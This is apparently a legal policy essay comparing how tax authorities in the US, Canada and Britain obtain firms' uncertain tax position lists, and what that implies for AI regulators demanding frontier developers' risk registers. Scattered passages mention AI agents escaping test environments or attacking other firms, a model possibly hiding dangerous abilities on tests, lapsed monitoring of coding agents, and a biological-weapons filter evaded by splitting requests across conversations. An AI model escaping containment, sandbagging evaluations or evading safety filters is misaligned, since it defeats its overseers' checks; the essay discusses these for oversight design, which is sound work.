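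The trial court refused to enforce the summons because Textron would not have needed a reserve, or the papers, "but for" the prospect of a dispute with the IRS. A divided appeal panel agreed, but the full First Circuit reversed the result by three votes to two in *United States v. Textron Inc. and Subsidiaries* (2009).

Judge Boudin, writing for the majority, held that protection depends on why a company writes a document, not on its subject. Textron wrote its papers to support its accounts and satisfy its auditor, and they would have been of little use to a lawyer arguing the case in court. He compared them to the accident report that a truck driver had to file under transport rules, which was not protected even though the accident might well lead to a lawsuit. He thought access would not discourage companies from preparing such papers, because securities law and accounting rules in effect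 required them. He answered Textron's complaint of unfairness by saying that "tax collection is not a game". The body that sets US accounting standards had taken a similar view in 2006. It was willing for its rules to give tax authorities a "roadmap" because they act in the public interest, unlike an ordinary opponent in a lawsuit.

Judge Torruella, joined in dissent by Judge Lipez, accused the majority of quietly dropping the court's own test, which protected documents written "because of" expected litigation even if they also served a business purpose. He said the majority had in effect replaced it with a narrower test that covered only documents "prepared for" use in litigation. He also thought that the percentages revealed the lawyers' final judgement of each dispute, so the spreadsheet would show the IRS where Textron was weak and how much Textron should be willing to pay to settle each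 item. In his view, the damage would extend beyond tax, because the IRS had conceded at the hearing that, under its reading, any party to a lawsuit could demand its opponent's analysis of the lawsuit's risks, including the sum set aside for losing.

The dissent is most convincing on what the law required Textron to write. Textron had to report a total reserve and give its auditor some evidence for it. No rule required a percentage for every item or candid notes from lawyers, so a company that feared disclosure could lawfully write less. The government answered that the auditor would still need enough detail to verify the reserve. That is probably true, but the company would then have to write only enough to satisfy the auditor, and a regulator would learn most from the notes that go beyond that.

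The Supreme Court declined to hear Textron's appeal, so the ruling binds courts only in the First Circuit's region, though another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had reached the same result in 1982.

### The Canadian order of 2015

A judge of the Federal Court of Canada went further than either American court. In *Minister of National Revenue v. BP Canada Energy Company* (2015), the tax authority wanted the company's records of its uncertain tax positions to help with current and future audits. The judge ordered BP Canada to produce the list of issues it had blacked out.

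BP Canada argued that the authority did not need the list to carry out its audit. According to Shafer and Schmid in *Canada*, the judge found it irrelevant whether the authority could complete a full audit without the list. It was enough that the list would help with current and later audits. It also did not matter that the Income Tax Act did not require BP Canada to keep the list, or that the list reflected the company's subjective views. The judge also rejected the objections that the company would be auditing itself, that the order was unfair and that the authority had acted in bad faith.

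This order was an almost pure case of general inspection, because the judge treated the list's usefulness as a sufficient reason to demand it. By that standard, a tax authority could ask every publicly traded company for its list every year. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned the order in 2017.

### The limits the IRS set itself

The IRS has used its power far less than the courts would allow. In 1981 it told its examiners to request auditors' tax accrual working papers only in "unusual circumstances" and only as a secondary source of facts. Examiners first had to take all reasonable steps to get the information from the company, and they needed a senior official's written approval. The U.S. Supreme Court cited these limits in *Arthur Young* as evidence that the IRS could be flexible, which made the justices less willing to restrict the power themselves.

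In a 1984 announcement, the IRS continued this approach, which became known as the policy of restraint. Under such a policy, a tax authority publishes an undertaking not to ask routinely for tax accrual working papers, but the undertaking does not limit its legal power.

In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other corporate scandals, the IRS announced an exception. It would seek the papers of companies that had used "listed transactions", the types it had publicly identified as tax avoidance. The list had fewer than three dozen types in 2009. A company that claimed benefits from one listed transaction would have to hand over its papers on that transaction, but a company that claimed benefits from several would have to hand over all its papers for the year. Under this rule, Textron's nine leasing deals exposed every doubtful item on its return.

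In April 2010, while defending the government's right to the papers, the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the IRS rarely used the power. It added that this policy of restraint would continue even if the IRS went ahead with a plan to make large companies disclose uncertain positions on their tax returns. That plan led to the form called Schedule UTP.

### Whether the US demands were really without suspicion

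In each of the main cases, the agency had some reason to be interested in the company before it made its demand.

| Company | What the agency already had | What it demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Salt producers (1950) | An earlier order against them, but no evidence of a new violation | Detailed reports on prices and terms of sale |
| Powell's laundry (1964) | An agent's sworn statement that he suspected inflated expenses | Records for two years it had already examined |
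| Amerada Hess (1984) | $7,830 of questionable payments and a criminal investigation | All of the auditor's files on the company |
| Textron (2009) | Nine listed transactions | All tax accrual working papers for 2001 |
| BP Canada (2015) | A question that the company had since answered | The full list of issues |

Among U.S. cases, the salt case comes closest to a demand without suspicion. The Supreme Court described the FTC's motive as "at most a suspicion, or let us say a curiosity". But the companies were already under a court decree that the FTC had a duty to police, so it was not questioning firms with clean records. Only the Canadian order clearly rested on the general usefulness of the list, and it was not upheld.

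American law does not require suspicion, but the IRS has usually had some before asking for a company's list. That suspicion did little to limit what the IRS could take. A few thousand dollars of odd payments led to a demand for all of an auditor's files, and leasing deals led to a demand for papers on unrelated items. A regulator required to state its reason would have had to limit its demands to the payments or the leases.

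The American experience supports a trigger-based rule more than it supports routine inspection. An AI regulator could publish a list of events that would open a firm's whole register, such as a serious incident, a failed outside evaluation or a missed filing. Most registers would then stay private most of the time. Supporters of routine inspection can cite *Morton Salt* and *Powell* for its legality, but not the IRS's record as proof that it works, because the IRS did not try it.

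### What an AI statute would need

The tax argument depends on laws that surround the summons power, and most AI regimes have no equivalent for some of them. A company owes a definite amount of tax, and its list of doubtful positions helps show whether it has paid that amount. A frontier developer's duties can be much vaguer. If a law mainly requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California's SB 53 does, a register entry is clearly relevant when it shows that the developer ignored its framework. The regulator would find it harder to justify asking for entries on risks that the framework does not mention. The EU AI Act suits the argument better, because almost any entry about a systemic risk would help show how well the developer has met its duty to assess and reduce such risks.

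The regulator would also need a power to demand records under a low standard of relevance. The US tax code covers anything that "may be relevant or material". The word "necessary" in Article 91 of the EU AI Act may set a higher standard, since a developer could argue that the Commission can assess its compliance without the register. BP Canada lost a similar argument before the trial judge in 2015, but the statute in that case covers any document that may relate to tax. California's Office of Emergency Services has no express power to demand the records behind a developer's summaries, so the case for relying on general inspection powers would fail there.

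The lack of a separate duty to write the register is harder to fix. In both *Arthur Young* and *Textron*, the judges responded to the concern about candour by citing securities law and auditors' power to refuse a clean opinion. An AI developer that fears inspection could record less in its register, and no equivalent of an auditor would refuse to certify its product. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to list and analyse their systemic risks, which supplies part of the duty but not the independent check. To meet Torruella's objection, a statute would have to specify how much detail each entry needs, because a duty to report only an overall level of risk would let firms omit everything else.

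A duty to keep the register would also weaken a developer's claim to work-product protection, because the register would look more like the truck driver's accident report. Without such a duty, a developer could have lawyers write up its worst risks after an incident, when it expects to be sued. The *Textron* majority would have found it harder to order disclosure of such papers. When the court put its order on hold pending appeal, it said the ruling covered only papers prepared in the ordinary course of business and shown to auditors. Lawyers' papers that had stayed inside the company would normally remain privileged.

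The statute should define the register too. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency's demand must not be too indefinite, and a developer whose findings are scattered across test reports, incident logs and messages could fairly ask what "the register" means. The regulator would also need powers to act on what it reads, because a developer that has recorded a risk and accepted it may not have broken any rule. The IRS, by contrast, can charge the extra tax when it finds a bad tax position.

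Finally, the US rulings do not address the danger of a leak. A leak of Textron's spreadsheets could not have helped anyone build a weapon, so the judges had no reason to weigh that kind of harm, and the four conditions in *Powell* do not include it. Textron's arrangement with its auditor suggests a partial solution. Ernst & Young read and discussed the spreadsheets while Textron kept them, and a statute could likewise let inspectors read a risk register on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

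## The case for requiring a stated reason first

Under a stated-reason rule, a regulator could read a risk register only to answer a question it had already raised with the firm, not to find out what to ask. In the leading case, Noël and two other judges overturned the Canadian order of 2015. They agreed that the wording of the tax authority's power was broad enough to cover BP Canada's list of uncertain tax positions, but refused the order because the authority no longer had a question to answer with the list.

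### From one question to a yearly demand

The audit of BP Canada's 2005 return started with ordinary checks. The auditor searched for missing refund interest and eventually found that the company had reported it in 2007, two years late. During the search, she noticed several entries in an account for disputed taxes and asked for the working papers behind them. BP Canada refused because the papers would show her its doubtful positions and the reasoning behind each one.

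In May 2010 the auditor assured BP Canada that she was not asking about the positions themselves. The company then offered its redacted copy, which she accepted while reserving the right to demand the full version if the copy did not settle the matter. The copy explained the entries, but it also showed amounts at risk well above the extra tax she planned to charge, so in June she formally demanded the missing parts. A court order kept the figures secret, but Noël had seen them and could understand why she felt justified in insisting.

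By October BP Canada had shown that the gap was in the opposite direction. The auditor commended the company for the explanation but demanded the list anyway, without checking the explanation. She made similar demands for 2006 and 2007, saying that the list would make the audits more cost-efficient and that she would ask for it in future years too. The tax authority had already reassessed the company's tax for 2005 and 2006 when it went to court in May 2012. It finished 2007 before the trial judge ruled, so by then the list could help only with audits of later years.

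### Why broad wording was not enough

BP Canada argued that the Income Tax Act gave auditors access to facts, and that its views on which positions the authority might challenge were opinions. Noël disagreed because the Act refers to "information", which includes knowledge, and knowledge can be subjective. In any case, it was a fact that BP Canada considered the positions uncertain. A document also did not have to be relevant to the tax owed, only to be one that "may relate" to it. Read alone, the words covered any document that could help an auditor.

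Noël then asked whether Parliament had meant the authority to use those words to get general access without giving a particular justification. The 2015 order was the first to allow this. He concluded that the context and purpose of the power required restraint.

Part of that context was the difference between self-assessment, in which a company may resolve arguable points in its own favour, and self-audit. Auditors are entitled to "all reasonable assistance", but Noël held that they "cannot compel taxpayers to reveal their 'soft spots'". The trial judge had found that the order did not require a self-audit, since BP Canada only had to hand over existing papers. Noël called this a distinction without a difference. Securities law required the company to write the list each year, so a yearly demand for it would make the company do the central part of the auditor's job.

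The other part concerned financial reporting. Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada (CPA Canada), the accountants' professional body, warned the court that companies would record less and tell their auditors less if the tax authority could always read the papers. Noël accepted the warning without data on what companies do. He reasoned that Parliament could not have intended a federal tax power to undermine provincial securities laws.

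The government cited *Arthur Young* and *Textron* to show that access had not damaged financial reporting in the United States. Noël replied that the American agency had acted on a trigger both times. He was right about that, but he wrongly described the *Arthur Young* summons as covering only papers relevant to the payment under investigation. It covered all of the auditor's files on the company. He also assumed that only the harm from unrestricted access could explain the American limits, but the agency might equally have held back to save effort or to stay on good terms with accountants.

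The judgment is weakest on the source of the limit. Noël admitted that the protection for soft spots was "an unwritten rule without clearly defined boundaries". A court that gave more weight to the text of the section could have upheld the order, as the trial judge did.

### The authority's own policy

Noël found further support in the tax authority's public statements. Its 2004 policy disclaimed general access to accountants' working papers to scrutinise them during an audit. The 2010 version was looser and let officials ask for tax accrual working papers, "although not routinely required". A draft of that version had allowed auditors to request the papers to speed up an audit and focus on the biggest issues, according to Mondaq (2010), but the authority removed that passage before publication. The auditor later gave BP Canada a similar reason.

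The trial judge had read the policy as permitting unrestricted access, which Noël said "turns the policy on its head". Noël held that the policy reflected a limit already in the Act. Even if he was wrong about that, he said, the trial judge should have used his discretion to refuse the order because the authority was defying its own published policy.

If an AI regulator publishes a policy of restraint, a court may hold it to that policy on this alternative ground, even where the statute is broad. But the protection would last only as long as the policy, and firms whose regulator had published no such policy could not use the argument.

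### What still counts as a reason in Canada

The judgment did not permanently bar the authority from getting the list. Everyone in the case agreed that the authority could have it if needed to answer a specific inquiry during an audit. Tax Notes International's *The Cameco Transfer Pricing Decision* (2018) contrasts general access, which would have the company perform the audit, with a specific question raised by the authority's own audit analysis. *Briefing Note*, by the Canadian law firm Lawson Lundell, points out that the court did not decide which justifications would be good enough.

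The Canada Revenue Agency chose not to appeal. In a statement, it called the facts unique to the case and promised to clarify when and why its auditors would ask for information (Canada Revenue Agency, 2017). *2018 CTF* (Canada Revenue Agency, 2018), an answer to tax practitioners, explains that the agency's updated guidance lets officials seek the papers if they are relevant to "specific risks or items under audit".

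The courts soon showed how little that might require. The Federal Court's *Minister of National Revenue v. Atlas Tube Canada ULC* (2018) concerned a report that the accountants Ernst & Young wrote for a steel group about to buy a competitor for $148 million. The report described the competitor's tax exposures over four years and estimated each position's chance of surviving a challenge. After the purchase, the agency audited Atlas Tube, a company in the same group, over the value placed on some shares and the interest rate on a $90 million debt, and it wanted the report. Atlas objected that the report would expose weak tax positions from earlier years that nobody was auditing.

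Justice Southcott agreed that at least some of the report amounted to tax accrual working papers, but he ordered Atlas to produce it. He read the BP Canada judgment as barring only general access in advance, "outside the context of an audit of particular issues", and here the agency was already auditing particular issues. The report did not have to be relevant to either issue, as long as it might be relevant to the tax Atlas owed. He decided this without opening the report, which stayed sealed in the court file.

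*Federal Court Sets a Low Bar For CRA to Obtain Tax Accrual* (Wahidie and Gotfried, 2019) concludes that the ruling limits the BP Canada decision. Atlas appealed, and Mondaq's *FCA To Hear Atlas Tube Appeal* criticised mainly the separate finding that legal privilege did not protect the report. The court's reasoning on access is a problem for anyone who wants a stated reason to limit what a regulator can obtain. If an open audit is a sufficient reason, an unresolved question about the value of some shares can give the tax authority access to a company's doubts about everything else.

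In *Minister of National Revenue v. Cameco Corporation* (2019), the Federal Court of Appeal ruled for the taxpayer. The tax agency wanted to interview about 25 employees of Cameco, a uranium producer, about its dealings with a foreign subsidiary. Justice Rennie held that the inspection power did not let auditors compel oral answers about tax liability. Companies must help auditors find the records that explain what they did, but they need not answer general questions about the assumptions behind a tax return. He cited the rule on soft spots and observed that Canada's food and drug, aviation and nuclear safety laws have a similar structure. The rule might therefore also help firms in safety disputes.

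But Rennie also gave auditors wide freedom to request documents. They decide the scope and direction of an audit, and a company cannot resist a request as disproportionate. A judge could still refuse an order if the agency wanted the documents for an ulterior purpose or for a purpose inconsistent with its own policy. After these two cases, a Canadian company could resist a request for a general guide to its weak points, but had much less protection once an auditor was examining a particular issue. Parliament later made some corporations report uncertain positions themselves.

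### Facts without risk grades

CPA Canada took no side in the BP Canada appeal but proposed a compromise. A company would disclose every transaction that could materially affect its tax, without grading how risky each one was. CPA Canada's *Taxpayer confidentiality vs. CRA audit needs* distinguishes the objective facts needed to work out the tax from subjective opinions, which the tax authority might see only in defined circumstances. The list would probably be longer than BP Canada's, because it would include large transactions that nobody doubted. Auditors would still have to decide which transactions to challenge.

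Noël did not adopt this compromise. He had already rejected the idea that the Act separates facts from opinions, and his own limit depended on why the authority wanted the papers.

For AI, the compromise would protect the wrong part of the register. In the invented entry about the filter for biological weapons questions, the regulator would learn that testers got 9 of 60 requests past the filter, but not that one evaluator thought the answers would help a novice, or that the firm rated the risk 10 out of 25. Staff might write more frankly if their opinions stayed private, but a leak would be nearly as dangerous, because an attacker would mostly want the facts. The compromise would also withhold what the EU's AI Office most needs, since the office cannot judge whether a firm assessed a risk properly without seeing the assessment.

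### Auditors' and advisers' papers in Britain and Australia

British law protects papers according to who holds them. Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008, *Information and inspection powers*, gives HMRC, the UK tax authority, wide powers to demand information, but HMRC generally cannot make auditors hand over their audit papers or tax advisers their advice. The schedule makes an exception for papers that explain something an accountant helped a client prepare for HMRC. *CH22340*, a page of HMRC's guidance for its officers, says they may find out how the accountant arrived at a particular entry, but only as far as that explanation requires.

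HMRC tested the exception in 2018, when it wanted papers from a firm that had both audited a company and prepared its tax return. Some of the papers concerned checks the firm had made as auditor, according to RPC's *HMRC cannot require an auditor to provide information*. HMRC argued that the exception applied because the firm had submitted the audited accounts with the return. Adams reports in *HMRC’s information powers* that the tribunal rejected this way around the protection.

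The exception comes close to a stated-reason rule that also limits scope. HMRC starts with an entry, gets an explanation and has no right to browse further. But Tax Journal notes that the schedule does not mention tax advice that the client holds. A list like BP Canada's, which the company wrote and kept itself, might therefore have no special protection in Britain.

The Australian Taxation Office limits its own access to documents by policy rather than statute. Under its "accountants' concession", it seeks certain confidential papers from outside accountants only in exceptional circumstances.

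A rule on the British model would do little to keep a developer's register private. It might be more useful for outside evaluators such as METR, which depend on firms giving them access voluntarily. A regulator could read the developer's register without reading the evaluator's working notes, unless it needed the notes to understand a result the developer had submitted.

### Does a developer have a right to keep its doubts private?

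Noël's argument begins with a company's entitlement to file a tax return on any reasonable basis. AI developers have a similar entitlement where the law leaves judgements about risk to them. Under California's SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. A developer could argue that its doubts about a lawful release are as private as a taxpayer's doubts about a lawful return.

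The comparison with BP Canada is weaker than it looks. BP Canada was unsure how the law applied to transactions it already understood, and risked owing tax and interest, whereas a developer is usually unsure what its model will do, and other people may be hurt if it is wrong. The EU AI Act requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk, and does not entitle it to settle every doubt in its own favour. The closest equivalent to an uncertain tax position would be an internal memo arguing that a near miss was not a reportable incident. A developer has a reasonable claim to keep such a memo private until the regulator asks about the incident.

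The self-audit objection is also much weaker where a law already requires a risk assessment. BP Canada wrote its list to satisfy securities law, and the tax authority wanted to use it. In the EU, however, the Commission enforces the law that requires the assessment, so the register would help it check whether the developer had done the assessment.

The objection is stronger where a developer reviews its own compliance, as signatories to the Code must do every year. It is also stronger in California, which asks only for a summary. If the state demanded the full register, it would be using records the developer wrote largely for itself.

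A tax authority also has other ways to act if it cannot see the list. In *Cameco*, the Federal Court of Appeal noted that when a taxpayer does not answer, the agency can draw inferences and charge tax on its own assumptions. The taxpayer must then prove those assumptions wrong, and a large company may have to pay half the tax immediately. An AI regulator cannot charge a developer for a suspected risk. The nearest equivalent would be a rule that treats a safeguard as ineffective until the developer proves it works, but none of the main AI laws contains such a rule.

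### Sufficient reasons in AI

A stated-reason rule for AI would need to specify which events justify a demand and which register entries the regulator may see after each one. Otherwise the same problem could arise as in *Atlas Tube*, where the reason did not limit how much of the document had to be disclosed. The examples below apply the *BP Canada* approach and add a limit on scope.

| What the regulator knows | What it could read | What would stay private |
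|---|---|---|
| An agent escaped from a test environment. | Earlier entries on containment, with the remedies and their dates | Entries on unrelated risks, such as biological weapons |
| Outside testers easily got past a safeguard that the firm had called strong. | The firm's own tests and rating of that safeguard | Entries on other safeguards |
| A new model scored worse than its weaker predecessor on a test for dangerous capabilities. | Entries on that test and on whether the model could have hidden its abilities | Results that show no anomaly |
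| An employee reported that the firm left a known fault out of a filing. | Every entry about that fault | The rest of the register |
| Next year's evaluation would be cheaper with a list of weak points. | Nothing | The whole register |

The surprising test score most closely resembles the mismatch that the BP Canada auditor found. Both justify a question, and both may have an innocent explanation, such as a badly designed test. The regulator should be able to check that explanation before the matter closes. The BP Canada auditor never checked the explanation for the mismatch, and Noël treated the company's figures as settled because the government had not challenged them. Checking matters more for AI, because a mistaken explanation of a failed safeguard could leave the fault in place, whereas one about a tax reserve costs the public some revenue.

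Requiring a stated reason is harder to defend when the known incident happened at another company. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator that could question only the firm with a known incident would have had no grounds to question Anthropic before that disclosure. The rule could let an incident at one developer justify asking all developers about the same kind of fault. Regulators would then no longer need to suspect each firm, but each firm would still get a specific question that it could finish answering.

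Requiring a stated reason first would work worst for faults that leave no sign outside the firm. A tax auditor can look for oddities in a return and the company's books, but an AI regulator may have only a published framework and a short summary. The gap Anthropic found in its filters for the contractor chats was a serious weakness that an outsider had little chance of noticing. A regulator that needed a reason to look would probably have had none until Anthropic chose to publish what it had found.

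## The case for a statutory list that firms must file

A statutory list would let a regulator learn of faults that show no outward sign, without reading the whole register. Every firm above a certain size would file the list by a date set in law and keep its analysis in its own records.

Canada and the United States both require companies to file lists of uncertain tax positions. Britain's counterpart is the uncertain tax treatment notification, and Australia's is the reportable tax position schedule. With a filing requirement, a company knows in advance what it will have to disclose, which it cannot know under general inspection, and the authority can learn of a problem without already suspecting one.

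### Canada's list after BP Canada

In the BP Canada case, Noël refused to read a yearly demand for firms' uncertain tax positions into a general inspection power. Parliament could still impose one expressly, and did so six years later. The government promised new disclosure rules in its 2021 budget and published a draft in February 2022, according to Cassels' *Mandatory Disclosure of Uncertain Tax Treatments Coming into Effect* (2022). The rules became law in June 2023, with those on uncertain positions in section 237.5 of the Income Tax Act. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Mandatory disclosure rules* cites a lack of timely information about aggressive tax planning and the weakness of earlier reporting rules as reasons for the change. Officials did not present it as a response to the judgment.

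A company with at least one uncertain tax position to report must file if it has to submit a Canadian tax return, holds assets of at least C$50 million, and has audited accounts, its own or its group's, prepared under international standards or others that listed companies use. Miller Thomson's *Reportable Uncertain Tax Treatment Rules* (2023) points out that the C$50 million test uses the company's own balance sheet, not the group's, so a small subsidiary of a very large group may not have to file. Many large private companies also do not have to file, because they do not normally have audited accounts under those standards.

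The company must list a tax treatment if uncertainty about it is "reflected" in the audited accounts. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Explanatory Notes Relating to the Income Tax Act and Other Legislation* (2023), this happens when the tax figures in the accounts do not match the treatment in the return. For example, a company might deduct $8 million of interest in its return while its accounts assume it will lose the deduction. Deciding to leave an amount out of the return also counts as a treatment. The department expects the information to be "readily available", since the company had to analyse its doubts to prepare the accounts. Tan (2025), in *2024-1042821E5 Application of 237.5*, a letter written for the tax agency, advised that the notes to the accounts count as well as the figures.

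Companies report on form RC3133, whose fields RSM Canada's *New forms launched to report mandatory disclosures* (2023) sets out. For each item, the company enters:

- the tax year and the legal provisions involved
- the amount, and whether the difference between the accounts and the return is temporary
- whether the item involves a valuation, a cross-border transaction or tax attributes such as paid-up capital
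- the relevant facts and the tax treatment
- any earlier official filing on the same matter

The form has no field for the company's chance of winning. Section 237.5 would have required BP Canada to describe, at least in outline, the issues it blacked out. Parliament therefore gave the agency much of the information the court had refused it.

Corporate tax departments tried to narrow the form before the agency finished it. In the Tax Executives Institute's letter, *Draft Reportable Uncertain Tax Treatments Form* (2023), they asked the agency to limit descriptions to facts and exclude "legal or other analysis". They also asked for one form for a whole corporate group, and for confirmation that a company would have to report an item only when the tax event occurred or the facts changed. The agency refused the last two requests.

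A company must report an uncertain position every year until it releases the amount from its accounts. A position from 2023 that is still on the balance sheet at the end of 2025 appears in three annual filings, while one that the company reverses in 2024 appears only in the 2023 filing. Under Tan's letter, a doubtful deduction that the company repeats each year counts as a separate item each time.

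### What an omission costs in Canada

A company that fails to report an item on time faces a penalty of C$2,000 a week, up to C$100,000, and the penalty applies separately to each item. If it files two items 30 weeks late, the calculation is:

2 items × 30 weeks × C$2,000 = C$120,000

Each item would reach its maximum after 50 weeks, for a total of C$200,000. The agency's headquarters must approve any penalty. The company has a due-diligence defence if it took the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken in comparable circumstances. The test is objective, so a tax director cannot rely on personal ignorance.

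These sums would hardly worry a company with tens of millions of dollars of tax at stake. The deadline for reassessing the tax matters more. KPMG's *Corporations — Report Uncertain Tax Treatments* (2024) explains that if a company does not file the form on time, the agency can reassess the tax until four years after the company does file, or three years for a Canadian-controlled private company. The extension covers only transactions related to the unreported treatment. A company that hides a position can therefore never be sure of keeping the money. Quebec requires a similar list but caps its penalty at C$5,000 per item, so the extended deadline matters even more there.

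Filing is not an admission that the treatment was wrong. But the company's analysis is not fully protected, because the agency keeps its ordinary audit powers. A listed item could give an auditor the specific question that the *BP Canada* judgment required, and she could then ask for the papers behind it. After *Atlas Tube*, the company might struggle to limit what else she could see.

### The American schedule

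The IRS proposed its own list of uncertain tax positions in January 2010. The original plan would have made companies describe each position and state the maximum tax at stake, without adjusting for their chance of winning. Commissioner Doug Shulman said the agency "could have asked for more", according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS Proposes Disclosure of Uncertain Tax Positions*.

Companies and their advisers objected that reporting the maximum could make a safe position look risky. *IRS Amends Plan for Uncertain Tax Positions* (Journal of Accountancy, 2010) reports that by September the IRS had dropped that requirement, along with one to explain the rationale for each position and the nature of the uncertainty. The IRS also phased in the form, Schedule UTP, starting with companies that had at least $100 million in assets for the 2010 tax year. The threshold fell to $50 million for 2012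 and $10 million for 2014, where it remains.

The IRS's current *Instructions for Schedule UTP (Form 1120)* (2022) require a company to list a tax position if the company or a related party has recorded a reserve for it in audited accounts. The company must also list a position for which it recorded no reserve because it expects to go to court and win. Without this second requirement, a company could leave out a position that it knew the IRS was unlikely to accept in a settlement. It need not list positions that are immaterial under accounting rules or certain enough to need no reserve.

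The company ranks its positions by the size of the reserve and marks any that make up at least 10 percent of the total. The IRS learns which positions are the largest but not how much the company has set aside for them. The company can give any rank to positions it expects to litigate, because they have no reserve.

Each item also needs a concise description. In one of the IRS's examples, a company completed one takeover, abandoned several others and deducted the costs of the failed attempts. It set up a reserve because it might have allocated too much of the cost to the failures. The IRS would reject a description that mentioned only the cost of investigating acquisitions. It would accept one explaining that the company divided its costs between completed and failed deals, and that the issue is whether the division was appropriate. Under the IRS's instructions, the company should not estimate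 its chances or argue either side.

The resulting lists are short. In 2014, 2,747 companies reported 6,320 positions, or about 2.3 each, according to National Law Review's *IRS uncertain tax position filings continue to rise*. For 2010, 49 percent of the schedules contained a single position, according to figures in Tax Notes. Two or three listed positions could save an IRS examiner a great deal of searching through a return as long as Textron's.

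### How the American list grew

In 2010 the IRS agreed not to require companies to disclose the nature of the uncertainty, but its 2022 instructions call for "all information pertaining to" it. A company that deducts the cost of fixing a roof, for instance, should explain why it considers the work a repair and not an improvement. This explanation reveals much less than an estimate of the company's chance of winning would, but it is closer to the reasoning that companies thought they had kept private.

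The same revision added columns for the line of the return where the position appears and the amount on that line. The amount helps an examiner find the transaction, but it is not the reserve. Companies must also identify certain rulings and regulations that contradict their position. Thomson Reuters' *Uncertain tax positions reporting changes finalized with revisions* reports that this requirement drew criticism during the public consultation.

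The scope of the duty to cite contrary authorities is less clear. Grant Thornton's *IRS releases final Schedule UTP and instructions for 2022* describes it as a general requirement that covers even court decisions that do not bind the company. The IRS's own page, *Uncertain tax position reporting*, suggests a narrower duty, because it connects the columns for these citations to companies that use the schedule in place of a separate disclosure form.

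A firm asked to accept a modest AI list could reasonably worry that the list would grow in the same way. Canada fixed its trigger, deadline and penalty in the statute but left the details of the form to the government. An AI statute could go further by expressly excluding some material, such as probability estimates and staff opinions, so that the regulator could not add it by revising the form.

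The IRS relies less on fines to get companies to complete the schedule. A complete and accurate entry can protect the company from certain penalties if the tax position later fails. When a description is inadequate, the IRS sends a letter asking the company to do better in future, but does not require it to correct the old filing. The IRS also expanded its policy of restraint when it introduced the schedule. If an examiner asks for certain papers on how the company prepared the schedule, the company may black out the reserves, the ranking calculations and drafts of the descriptions.

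| | Canada's section 237.5 | US Schedule UTP |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | C$50 million in assets | $10 million in assets |
| Trigger | Uncertainty reflected in audited accounts | A reserve in audited accounts, or no reserve because the company expects to win in court |
| Description | Facts, tax treatment and legal provisions | Facts, the issue, legal provisions and the place in the return |
| Size of the doubt | An amount for each item | A rank, with a mark for items of at least 10 percent of total reserves |
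| Chance of winning | Not required | Not required |
| Repetition | Every year until the company releases the amount | Once for each year's tax position |
| Main pressure to file | C$2,000 a week per item, up to C$100,000, and an open deadline for reassessment | Protection from certain penalties after full disclosure |

### What the tax lists get from the accounts

Both countries borrowed their trigger from accounting. This saves work, because the company has already decided which positions are doubtful, and it makes the list harder to manipulate. To keep a position off the list, the company would usually have to leave it out of the accounts too, and an independent auditor might object. The company also has a reason not to inflate a reserve, since doing so lowers the profit it reports to investors.

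The drawback is that the entries the tax authority receives also depend on companies' accounting choices. In one of the IRS's examples, two companies each have two research projects and claim a tax credit for them. One accounts for each project separately, while the other groups its spending by function. Each must list its tax positions the way it grouped them in its accounts, so similar research can produce different entries.

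It is also difficult to report facts without revealing the odds. Under the international standards, a Canadian company records the effect of an uncertain position when it concludes that the authority probably won't accept it. An entry on the list therefore shows the agency that the company expects to lose the argument. The amount can reveal more. If $10 million of tax is at stake and the company enters $6 million, calculated by weighting the possible outcomes, an auditor who worked out the full $10 million could infer that the company put its chance of losing at about 60 percent. Companies may instead use the single most likely amount, which would not reveal the odds this way. The American ranking avoids the problem by keeping the reserves off the form.

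Repeating an item every year, as Canada requires, shows how long a doubt has lasted. But neither country requires a company with nothing to report to say so. The IRS tells such companies not to file a blank schedule, yet according to The Tax Adviser (2014), an average of 35 filers a year filed one anyway for 2010 and 2011, apparently to declare that they had no uncertain positions. Such a declaration is useful because without it the authority cannot tell a company with no doubtful positions from one that left them out.

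### A specimen AI list

An AI statute on this pattern could require each frontier developer to file a yearly list of weaknesses in safeguards, tests and monitoring systems. The list would include every recorded weakness that could contribute to a severe harm named in the law and that the developer had not fully resolved by the filing date. The two items below are invented, and the first adapts the earlier example of a biological weapons filter.

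| Field | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | On sale since last year | In internal use only |
| Safeguard affected | Filter for questions about biological weapons | Monitoring of AI agents that write code |
| Facts | The filter misses some requests that a user spreads over several conversations. Testers got 9 of 60 past it. | Logging was off for one group of agents for 19 days. The firm cannot fully reconstruct what they did. |
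| Rank | 1 | 2 |
| First listed | Last year | This year |
| Related filing | None | Incident report filed in May |
| Remedy | A new filter is due in six weeks. The firm missed the date it gave last year. | Logging is back on. The firm's review is unfinished. |
| What stays in the register | The test questions, the evaluators' disagreement about the danger and the firm's risk score | The investigators' theories and the firm's risk score |

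In the remedy field, the firm would state when it expects to repair the fault. If it also had to list unrepaired weaknesses again each year, the regulator could see when a known weakness had lasted for more than a year and the firm had missed its own deadline. If the firm had to list a weakness only once, as on the American schedule, the regulator could lose track of it. The firm should also list a fault again if it carries over into a new model, much as a Canadian company lists each year's deduction separately.

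The ranking is useful too, though a developer has no reserves to add up and so could not mark items that make up 10 percent of the total. The ranks would also be easier to manipulate. A company that changes a tax position's rank by altering its reserve also changes its reported profit, but a developer could move an embarrassing item down its list without affecting its profit.

Leaving out the odds would do little to limit the damage from a leak. The first item doesn't include the test questions, but an attacker could still learn from it to spread a request over several conversations. A safer description might mention only "a known gap in the biological filter", but that would be as uninformative as the takeover description that the IRS would reject. As a compromise, firms could file the affected safeguard, the rank and the repair date, and let inspectors read the technical facts on site.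 The filed list would then be less useful on its own, and the regulator would need the power to see the rest.

### Finding a trigger without audited accounts

The specimen depends on the developer having written the weakness down, which no auditor requires. If managers told testers to report problems only in conversation, the firm could have nothing to file, and it would owe no penalty under a rule that covered only recorded weaknesses.

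The closest existing duty is in the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. A statute could require firms to report every decision to accept a risk despite a known weakness. But firms make these decisions themselves, so a developer could keep its list short by describing weaknesses as too minor to affect its conclusions.

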